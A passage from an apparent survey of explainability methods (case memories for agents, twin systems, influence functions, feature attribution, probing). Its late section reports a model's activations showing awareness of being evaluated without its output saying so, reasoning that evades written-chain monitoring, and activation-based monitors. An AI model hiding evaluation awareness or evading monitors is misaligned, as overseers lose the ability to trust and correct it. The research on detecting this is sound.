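ProtoPDebug corrects a trained network by fine-tuning it, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they write that editing the knowledge in such a network is "nearly impossible". It is hard, though, to limit a change to what someone intended and to show that it worked. An engineer who changes the case base can work out exactly which votes the change affects, whereas one who changes the weights has to test the network on many inputs and may still miss a side effect.

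Unlearning is the hardest task, because the only certain method is to retrain the network without the unwanted examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues object that editing weights to suppress unwanted content can fail, and that it starts from weights the content has already shaped. They argue that such editing would not satisfy a legal request for deletion, but they don't cite a ruling. Their objection also applies to a visual memory whose encoder learned from the deleted photograph.

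Updating the weights is also slower. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed four days of graphics-processor time to train a linear readout for ImageNet, 64 times what they needed to compute the embeddings for a vote. The comparison probably overstates the vote's advantage, because training a readout on stored embeddings should take much less time. In their code, the vote took about twice as long as the readout to classify the test photographs, though they expect faster search software to close that gap.

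Fine-tuning can change what the encoder treats as similar, which editing the cases cannot do. It is therefore the better choice when a system needs new distinctions, as with the tissue images. A linear readout is also likely to be better when the classes never change, since it needs training only once and is nearly three points more accurate on ImageNet. An editable store is most useful when classes, labels or permissions change often.

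### Case memories for language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks in steps using tools such as web search, now often keep a memory of past tasks. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly models this memory on case-based reasoning. Each case records a task, the plan the agent followed and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the system retrieves similar cases and puts them in the language model's prompt. Afterwards it stores the new task, plan and outcome as another case, without ever changing the language model's weights.

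Zhou and colleagues write the probability that the agent chooses a plan as

P(plan | task, memory) = Σ P(case | task, memory) × P(plan | task, case)

where the sum runs over all stored cases. The first factor is the chance of retrieving a case, and the second is the chance that the language model produces the plan after reading it. In a nearest-neighbour vote, a retrieved case always adds its weight to its own label. Here the language model may produce the same plan whichever case it reads, and then the memory has no effect on the answer at all.

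The cases help on average. On seven sets of research questions, the agent's score rose from 59.9 without cases to 64.5 with four, and was slightly lower with 32 than with four. Cases collected on some sets also raised scores on others by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The evidence for continual learning is weaker. Over five rounds, the best version with a case memory improved from 80.5% to 85.4%, but the version without one improved more, from 78.7% to 84.5%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the case memory. The best version also trains a small network to choose the cases, so "no retraining" is true only of the language model.

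Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to imitate a retrieved case when its task closely resembles the current one. This spreads mistakes, since an agent that copies a bad case may store the result as another bad case. They tested different rules for storing cases with three agents, one that answered questions about medical records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network.

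| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting cases | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that an automatic check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agent did worse when it stored every new case than when it stored none. The last row shows results with a simulated careful human checker, but agents in actual use rarely have the right answers available for comparison. The automatic check replaced this checker well on medical records but poorly on driving, where the agent did worse than with its starting cases alone.

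Xiong and colleagues also recommend deleting cases that the agent seldom retrieves or that have led to poor results. Smyth and Keane's experiment suggests that deleting seldom-retrieved cases is risky. The risk is smaller here because a language model can attempt a task without any cases, which the house-valuation system could not do.

Many agents store short lessons instead of whole episodes because people can read and edit lessons more easily. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they retrieve. Performance usually fell sharply when they emptied past episodes, shuffled their steps or replaced them with unrelated ones, but it hardly changed when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols. This held for recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

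One of the agents had only lessons to guide it. Removing them made it perform worse, but replacing them with symbols that filled the same space made little difference. The agent therefore benefited from having some text there but did not depend on its content, so there was little reason to expect that correcting a lesson by hand would change its behaviour.

Whole episodes don't always help either. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that supplying past episodes did not increase the number of problems solved, even when the agent was guaranteed to receive the right one. The agents referred to only about a quarter of the names in a raw episode, such as those of files and functions. The same memory helped agents of middling ability and made the strongest ones worse, so better models may gain less from their cases. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*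 (2026) warns that some retrieved memories look relevant but harm the answer, and proposes selecting memories by their effect instead of their resemblance to the task.

These memories also need maintenance. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), written memories become stale, repetitive or contradictory as they accumulate, and large collections are hard to audit. Deleting an episode also leaves behind any lessons drawn from it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that links each lesson to its source evidence so that the agent can check whether the lesson applies. The same links could help a person find every lesson that came from a bad episode.

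Some designers deliberately give up an editable store to save space in the prompt. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that collect experience as readable text and periodically train it into the model's weights. After this training, deleting the text doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

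## Finding cases to explain a network that did not use them

To explain a network that has no case base, someone has to choose cases from its training data, and the explanation is only as good as the reason for choosing them.

Past cases may be chosen to explain a prediction only because the network represents them much as it represents the new input. They may also be chosen because a second, case-based system uses them to reach the same answer, or because their outcomes, suitably weighted, add up to the prediction. The strongest reason for choosing them is that the network would have predicted something else if it had been trained without them, but this is also the hardest to establish.

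### Neighbours in the network's embedding

The simplest method shows the training cases whose embeddings are nearest to the new input's. Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed this in 1999 for a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. They compared a patient's hidden-layer activations with those of all the training patients and offered the closest ones as the explanation. Comparing activations is better than comparing the raw records, because the distance at least comes from the network.

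But an ordinary distance gives every number in the embedding equal weight, while the network weights them differently. Suppose the bank's network reduces each applicant to two numbers and calculates its refusal score by doubling the first, so the second has no effect.

| Applicant | Embedding | Distance from the new applicant | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant | (3, 1) | – | 6 |
| P | (3, 4) | 3 | 6 |
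| Q | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Q is nearest, although the network gave Q a much lower score. P is farther away only because of a number that has no effect on refusals. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, recommend multiplying each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class before measuring distance. This puts the new applicant at (6, 0), with P at distance 0 and Q at distance 4. The search now tends to find cases that the network would put in the same class for similar reasons.

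### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a fuller arrangement that they call a twin system. A network and a nearest-neighbour system work separately on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour system uses the network's feature weights to find cases that explain them. If the network estimates the price of a house, for example, its twin looks for past sales that are similar in the features that most affect the network's estimate.

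A network doesn't come with a list of feature weights, so researchers have to extract them. From 1999 onwards, a group at KAIST, a Korean research university, tried several ways. One was to set a feature to zero, record how much the prediction changed, and average the change over all the training data, which gives the same weights for every input. Nugent and Cunningham's blood alcohol program instead varied one drinker's details, ran the network on each variant and fitted a linear model to the predictions. It then used the model's coefficients as feature weights when searching for similar drinkers.

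In practice, weights for a single input are not clearly better than weights shared by all inputs, though they make more sense in principle because a feature can matter in one region of the data and not in another. Keane and Kenny report that LIME, a popular method that also fits a linear model around one input, did not do appreciably better in twin systems than shared weights. The best results came from DeepLIFT, which passes a prediction's score back through the network's layers.

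Keane and Kenny's *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) gives an example of a network that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The case-based twin finds training images labelled 0 that look very like a 6, so the mistake seems reasonable given the training data. It is a good hypothesis that these images caused the error, but to confirm it, someone would have to remove them, retrain the network and check whether it then classified the digit correctly.

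Keane and colleagues regard a twin as more credible if its predictions match the network's. This check is necessary because a twin that gives a different answer can't be explaining the network's. But when both systems are accurate, a match is weak evidence that they work the same way. Two classifiers that are each right 98% of the time must agree on at least 96% of inputs, even if their methods are unrelated. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies here too, because the nearest-neighbour system only approximates the network.

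### Weights that add up to the prediction

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) uses a more exact notion called example attribution, which gives each training example a weight so that the weighted sum of the examples' labels equals the prediction. In an equal vote among ten neighbours, each neighbour has a weight of 1/10 and every other example has a weight of zero. If eight of the ten are cats, the score for "cat" is 0.8.

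Dong and colleagues get such weights from a deep network by taking the embedding from one of its layers and letting the nearest neighbours vote. The weights explain the vote exactly, but they explain the network only to the extent that the vote resembles it. On three collections of small images, the vote was about as accurate as the network when the researchers chose a suitable layer. An operator could therefore use the vote to make predictions. If the operator keeps the network's predictions instead, the cases shown with them are not what the network used to make them.

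The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, the middle layers retrieved cars with a similar bonnet and headlights, and the last few retrieved vehicles in general, some of which looked nothing like the car. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to the network's with layers 16 and 19 but fell sharply with layer 15. The network used all 20 such layers for every prediction. The method can therefore produce 20 lists of neighbours for the same photograph, but it does not identify any of them as the network's reasons.

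### A linear fit as a sum over cases

In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model to the embeddings from the network's last hidden layer and rewrite its prediction as a weighted sum over all the training cases. They derive the weights from this model instead of choosing neighbours.

Let φ(x) be the embedding of an input x, let Φ be a table with the embedding of one training case in each row, and let r be the list of the cases' outcomes. A least-squares fit looks for the feature weights v that make Φv as close as possible to r. The solution satisfies

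ΦᵀΦ v = Φᵀ r, so v = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ r

provided that the inverse exists. The prediction for x is φ(x)ᵀv, which is the usual sum over features. Substituting the solution for v gives

prediction = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ r

Everything in front of r depends on the embeddings and not on the outcomes. Collecting it into one list of weights, with one weight for each case, gives

α(x) = Φ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x) and prediction = α₁(x) r₁ + α₂(x) r₂ + … + αₙ(x) rₙ

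The two sums are always equal, so the same prediction can be split by feature or by case.

In a small example, three cases have two features each: (1, 0) with outcome 2, (0, 1) with outcome 3, and (1, 1) with outcome 5. Feature weights of 2 and 3 fit these outcomes exactly. For the input (2, 1), the prediction is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, with 4 from the first feature and 3 from the second. Splitting the prediction by case uses the inverse of ΦᵀΦ. ΦᵀΦ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying the inverse by the input gives (1, 0), and multiplying Φ by that gives the case weights 1, 0 and 1. The table also shows the weights for the input (2, 0).

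| Case | Outcome | Weight for (2, 1) | Contribution | Weight for (2, 0) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2/3 | 10/3 |
| Prediction | | | 7 | | 4 |

For (2, 0), the case (0, 1) has a negative weight, so raising its recorded outcome lowers the prediction. If that outcome were 6 instead of 3, the prediction would fall from 4 to 2. This makes sense for a linear model. A higher outcome for (0, 1) suggests that the second feature is worth more, which leaves less of the third case's 5 for the first feature, the only one (2, 0) has. But people reasoning from precedent wouldn't lower their estimate of a house's price because a comparable house sold for more.

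The split by case is also not unique. Weights of 2, 0 and 0 also give the prediction 4 for (2, 0), and none is negative. The formula picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that rebuild the input's embedding from the cases' embeddings. This rule is mathematically convenient and does not come from the network.

### Testing the decomposition

Yan and colleagues ask when these weights can be interpreted as relevance in case-based decision theory, which economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1995. The theory scores an action by adding up its returns in past cases, each weighted by the case's relevance to the current decision. Relevance can't be negative, so the weights can be interpreted this way only if none is below zero.

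The first test used an artificial world in which a known rule of this kind determined the return of each of three actions. The researchers trained networks on 500 examples and compared the decomposition with the rule. The total support for each action matched almost perfectly (correlation 0.996), but the contributions of individual cases matched less well (0.600). Only about 17 of the 30 cases with the largest contributions were the same in both. Every decomposition contained negative weights, although the rule had none.

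This is good recovery of the totals and moderate recovery of the cases behind them. Even the moderate result should be read with caution. The rule drew on 20 hidden cases that were not among the 500 training examples, so the researchers had to construct the reference contributions for the training examples from each example's return and its similarity to the input.

Yan and colleagues next tested bids in an electricity market. They used real demand data from PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, and simulated the returns from a low, a medium and a high bid. They compared the network with a separate case-based model that weighted the 50 most similar past situations. The two chose the same bid for 95.9% of inputs, but their scores for the high bid had a correlation of only 0.112. Two systems can agree on the best bid while scoring the others quite differently, so agreement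 in output does not show that the network reasons from cases.

The researchers then decomposed predictions for 250 bidding inputs. Every decomposition had negative weights, which made up 44% of the weights on average. By Yan and colleagues' own condition, none of these decompositions describes reasoning from relevant cases, although each one still adds up correctly.

The linear fit chose the same action as the network for 99.2% of bidding inputs, 98.3% of inputs in a task based on census incomes and 95.3% in one based on credit-card defaults. Yan and colleagues also prove that the two must choose the same action whenever the fit's preferred action outscores every other by more than twice the largest gap between the fit's scores and the network's. This condition held for 95.5% of the bidding inputs. The proof does not show that the listed cases were the reason for the network's choice.

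A short list of cases can even support a different answer from the one it is meant to explain. For one input, the fit scored the low bid 7.99 higher than the medium bid. Yan and colleagues list three cases in favour of the low bid, which contributed about 0.11 to 0.12 each, and three against, which contributed between −0.29 and −0.40 each. Together the six favour the medium bid by 0.70. The low bid won because the other 13,426 training cases contributed a total of 8.70 in its favour. In a nearest-neighbour vote among ten cases, those ten determine the whole prediction.

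The order of the list is also sensitive to noise. In the artificial world, the researchers added random errors to the returns, with a spread 40% as large as that of the returns. The fit still chose the network's action 94.5% of the time, but only about 20 of the 30 cases with the largest contributions stayed the same.

The most direct test is to delete the cited cases. Yan and colleagues removed the ten cases that most supported a decision and refitted the model. The chosen action's lead shrank by about 0.2%, which they could not distinguish from the effect of removing ten cases at random. The three-case example shows how this can happen. The case (1, 0) contributes 2 to the prediction of 7, but without it the other two cases still give feature weights of 2 and 3, so the prediction doesn't change. A case's contribution is its part of the prediction in one fit, and it doesn't measure how much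 the prediction depended on that case.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are meant to measure that dependence by predicting, without retraining the network, what would change if it were retrained with one example removed. They are the best-known method of training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's output. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

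Changing the outcome of (1, 1) from 5 to 6 shows the difference. No linear rule then fits all three cases exactly. The best fit has feature weights of 7/3 and 10/3, and its prediction for (2, 1) is 8. For a linear fit, the influence function estimates that removing a case changes the prediction by minus the case's weight times its error (the recorded outcome minus the fitted one).

| Case | Outcome | Contribution to the 8 | Error | Estimated change on removal | Actual change after refitting |
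|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | +1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

The case (1, 0) contributes 2 to the prediction, but removing it raises the prediction because its low outcome was lowering the fit. The influence function gets the direction of the change right for every case but underestimates its size, because it calculates the effect of slightly reducing a case's weight and extrapolates linearly to full removal. With only three cases, removing one changes the fit too much for this to be accurate. In a linear fit to thousands of cases, the error is usually small.

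For a neural network, the influence of a training example z on a new input q is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. ∇L lists how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters increased slightly. If the lists for z and q are similar, then training on z also improves the answer to q. H describes how the loss curves around the trained network, and its inverse accounts for the same small push moving the network further in some directions than in others.

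*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains why the formula is less reliable here than in the linear example. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train networks that far. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula usable, but it then no longer measures quite the effect of removing an example. Even with a perfect calculation, the effect of one missing example can be hard to detect, because retraining a network from a different random start also changes its answers. Removing examples one at a time can also miss the effect of removing them all, as with the stored photographs of a rare bird.

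H is also far too large to compute for a modern network, which has billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers replace it with approximations such as K-FAC, which treats the network layer by layer, or leave it out and compare the gradients.

### Matching a language model's words to its training text

A language model's training data can contain trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), so influence functions require a great deal of computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for exact matches instead. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

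OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of the model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the ones made up of the rarest combinations of tokens, about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their keywords match the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The search is fast because the researchers sort every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the words that follow, so a program can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

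When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open training documents containing the same words and follow a link to the original web page. This helps users check a fact or find a borrowed phrase. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of pages that worded it differently.

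Exact matching can also miss a document that the model copied from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

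### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that the training documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect a language model's answer about it. They studied a model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 365 million passages of its training data. If a model correctly answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a document that states this is the natural one to cite, but other documents may have affected the answer more.

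An influence method called TrackStar and two ordinary search methods each retrieved passages for 5,415 facts. For each fact, a method scored 1 if a passage stating the fact ranked first, 1/2 if the highest such passage ranked second, and so on. A second test trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Search method | Score for finding a passage that states the fact | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
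|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko (nearest neighbours in a separate text embedding) | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Keyword search was twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

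Some of the influential passages suggest how the model was guessing. It correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the most influential passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model had probably learned that the name is Ethiopian. A reader would reject that passage as irrelevant, but it may explain the answer more faithfully than a biography of the right man would. Other results were just noise. The top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and games.

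The extra training step is an imperfect test of influence because it measures what a finished model can still learn from a passage, rather than what the model learned from it during training. If a passage established a fact early on, the model may have nothing left to learn from it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this explains some odd results for very common facts. They also found that the influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between passages that influence a prediction and passages that state the fact may be narrower in today's much larger models.

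### Removing the evidence and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in November 2026 by controlling the training data. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common. If only the first model got the fact right, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good influence method should find them.

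The full model knew roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported. After the removal of the sentences that a person would cite for these facts, the other model failed on only 261 of them. It evidently did not need those sentences for the rest, perhaps because it could guess from related facts or because the filter missed some wordings.

For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, at most 26% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, 19% mentioned both parts and 66% mentioned only one. Influence functions did better on some points of grammar, which suggests that simple patterns of words are easier to trace than facts. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the same construction.

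In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found one cause of such failures and a partial remedy. They taught a language model invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so that it could learn them only from the researchers' documents. An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced that share to almost zero. Neighbours in the model's own embedding were poor guides to the sources in every version of the test.

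The evidence for a fact usually sits in a few tokens of a document, and the standard methods average those tokens with all the others. They also give little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct next token, the usual loss multiplies that token's effect by 1 − p. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore keeps a hundredth of its effect, even if it states the fact. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. Across six methods, these changes raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

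They then removed the highest-ranked documents from another collection and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, the new loss increased the drop from 30% to 46%. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible list of documents, because removing the cases reduced the model's accuracy on the facts.

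This evidence concerns groups of documents, though, and facts that a model learned in a short round of extra training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. Anyone who plans to act on a list of influential documents should therefore first test the effect of removing them from the training data, at least on a smaller model. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that mistakes could lead to unfair payments to data owners or the deletion of documents unrelated to the problem.

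## What feature attribution and probing show that cases do not, and the reverse

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may ask which entries on the form counted against the application, a regulator may ask whether the neural network encodes the applicant's age, and a manager may ask whether the records of earlier borrowers support the refusal. Feature attribution suits the first question, probing the second and similar cases the third, and each method is misleading when used to answer another's question.

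| | Feature attribution | Probing | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which parts of this input mattered? | What information do the network's activations carry? | Which past examples bear on this answer? |
| What it needs | The network and usually a baseline for comparison | Activations, and examples labelled with the fact in question | Stored examples and permission to show them |
| What it guarantees | With some methods, scores that add up to the prediction minus the baseline | That a classifier can recover the information | The exact effect of each case if the cases vote, and nothing if a program found them afterwards |
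| How it fails | People take a score as a forecast of what a change would do | The network holds the information but doesn't use it | People guess wrongly why the cases are similar |

### Scores that add up

Let f(x) be the score that a network gives to an input x with p features. Many attribution methods divide this score among the features so that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

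where φ₁ is the first feature's share, and so on. The baseline is a point of comparison, such as the whole training set or a completely black picture. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if its scores always satisfy this equation.

Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete. SHAP replaces the baseline's values with the input's values one feature at a time, records how much the output changes, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's small effects along the way.

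Suppose a model multiplies two features, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 6, and both methods give each feature a score of 3. The scores add up to the output, but setting either feature to zero would reduce the output to 0, so a feature's score is not the effect of removing it.

The sign of an attribution score can also mislead. Suppose two networks each base their approval score only on income. Both give 30 points to the baseline income of £20,000 and 70 to the applicant's income of £40,000, so any complete method must give income an attribution score of +40 in both cases. If the first network gives 80 points to an income of £45,000 and the second gives 60, a pay rise to that level would help the applicant with the first network and hurt with the second.

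Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone tries to tell from a feature's score alone whether the network behaves in one way or another near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any network that has it, and specificity is the lowest chance of clearing any network that does not. For complete methods that also satisfy a condition called linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do,

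specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss is as good as the score for inferring how a network behaves near the applicant. The proof works because the score also depends on the baseline, which may lie far from the applicant. A flexible network can have any shape there, so two networks can behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still produce the same score.

The theorem concerns the worst networks an architecture could represent, which ordinary training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the results with the methods' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as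 each feature changes slightly. On images, no method did much better than guessing, but these tests were of single pixels, so they are weak evidence about heatmaps that highlight whole regions.

They recommend changing the feature and running the network again instead. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the networks that respond to the watermark, without ever flagging one that doesn't. The calculation assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change.

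### Features that stand in for each other

Attribution also has difficulty with correlated features. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together in the bank's records. One network may rely mostly on income and another mostly on savings, and both may predict defaults equally well. A faithful ranking then puts a different feature first for each network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

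Two networks may rank the same features differently, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An applicant refused by one network needs an explanation of that network. An economist who wants to know what predicts default should rank income and savings equally. Cases have the same problem, because retraining the encoder may change the nearest neighbours.

### Heatmaps that ignore the network

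A heatmap can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks that, as Yan and colleagues summarise them, test whether explanations depend on the learned model and data. One check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other compares the heatmaps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. Heatmaps made from plain gradients changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the layers, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the upper layers were randomised. These heatmaps looked much like the output of a program that finds edges.

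Alexander Binder and colleagues objected in 2023 that the test is less decisive than it seems. Randomising the upper layers leaves strong signals from the lower ones in place, so even a good heatmap should change only partly. Noisy, uninformative maps also pass easily. The test is therefore good for catching a method that draws edges regardless of what the network has learned, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

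The same check would be useful for cases. An untrained encoder may well retrieve pictures with similar colours, which could look like sensible neighbours. If an engineer finds them as persuasive as the trained encoder's neighbours, then how persuasive the neighbours look is no evidence that the trained encoder has learned anything relevant.

### Information that is present but unused

An engineer trains a probe, such as the one for applicants over sixty, on the activations of one layer and tests it on examples held back from training. High accuracy alone proves little. If 90% of applicants are under sixty, a probe that always predicts "under sixty" is right 90% of the time. A powerful probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a control task, each word gets a random label,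 which the probe can learn only by memorising it. Suppose a probe gets 95% on a grammatical task and 90% on the control. The 95% is weak evidence about the network, because the probe does almost as well by memorising. If it got 60% on the control, the 95% would be much stronger evidence.

A control task still doesn't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Suppose, as before, that the bank's network reduces each applicant to two numbers and doubles the first to get the refusal score. Suppose also that the second number is high only for people over sixty. A probe would identify the applicants over sixty perfectly, although the second number has no effect on the score.

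An engineer can test for use by changing the activations and running the rest of the network. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction that the probe uses to detect age, the engineer can remove that direction by calculating

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

For an applicant with activations (3, 1) and the probe direction (0, 1), this gives (3, 0). The refusal score stays at 6, so the network did not use this direction. If the probe had found the direction (1, 1), the same formula would give (1, −1), and the score would fall to 2.

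Such a fall shows that the network uses something along that direction, though not necessarily age. If older applicants also tend to have smaller debts, the same direction may carry information about debt. The changed activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. An intervention is still much better evidence than a probe alone.

### Reading activations in late 2026

*LatentQA* points out that ordinary probes return a number or a single word. It describes a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about activations. With this model, an engineer doesn't have to train a new probe for every fact, but the answers come from another neural network and need checking.

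*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that researchers can't check the text directly because nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes.

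The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable explanations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts helped reveal cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, which is essential because a text could be good enough for the second copy to rebuild an activation and still mislead a human reader.

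Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason for the change is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

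A probe can be useful for monitoring a model without explaining its behavior. If the probe reliably detects that the model is about to break a rule, the operator can stop the model whether or not the model uses the information the probe found. Explaining why the model broke the rule also requires evidence that the model used that information. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early progress on this with a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions of the tool did.

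Some researchers still expect to understand networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons have an understandable role, even in very large models. Researchers had long doubted this because of neurons such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes such neurons to design faults in the early image network those researchers studied, and reports that ordinary improvements to it made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

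Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, people could name the numbers in an embedding, which would help case-based systems too. A system could then explain that two photographs were close because of, say, their fur and ears, much as the bank can explain a distance by income and debt.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

One way to compare the three methods is to test them on a classifier that relies on an irrelevant cue. In practice, one network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created the problem deliberately so they would know the right answer. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays and added the hospital tag "MGH" to the training images of children before puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pattern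 of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of those images moved to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

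They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average similarity, where 1 means identical.

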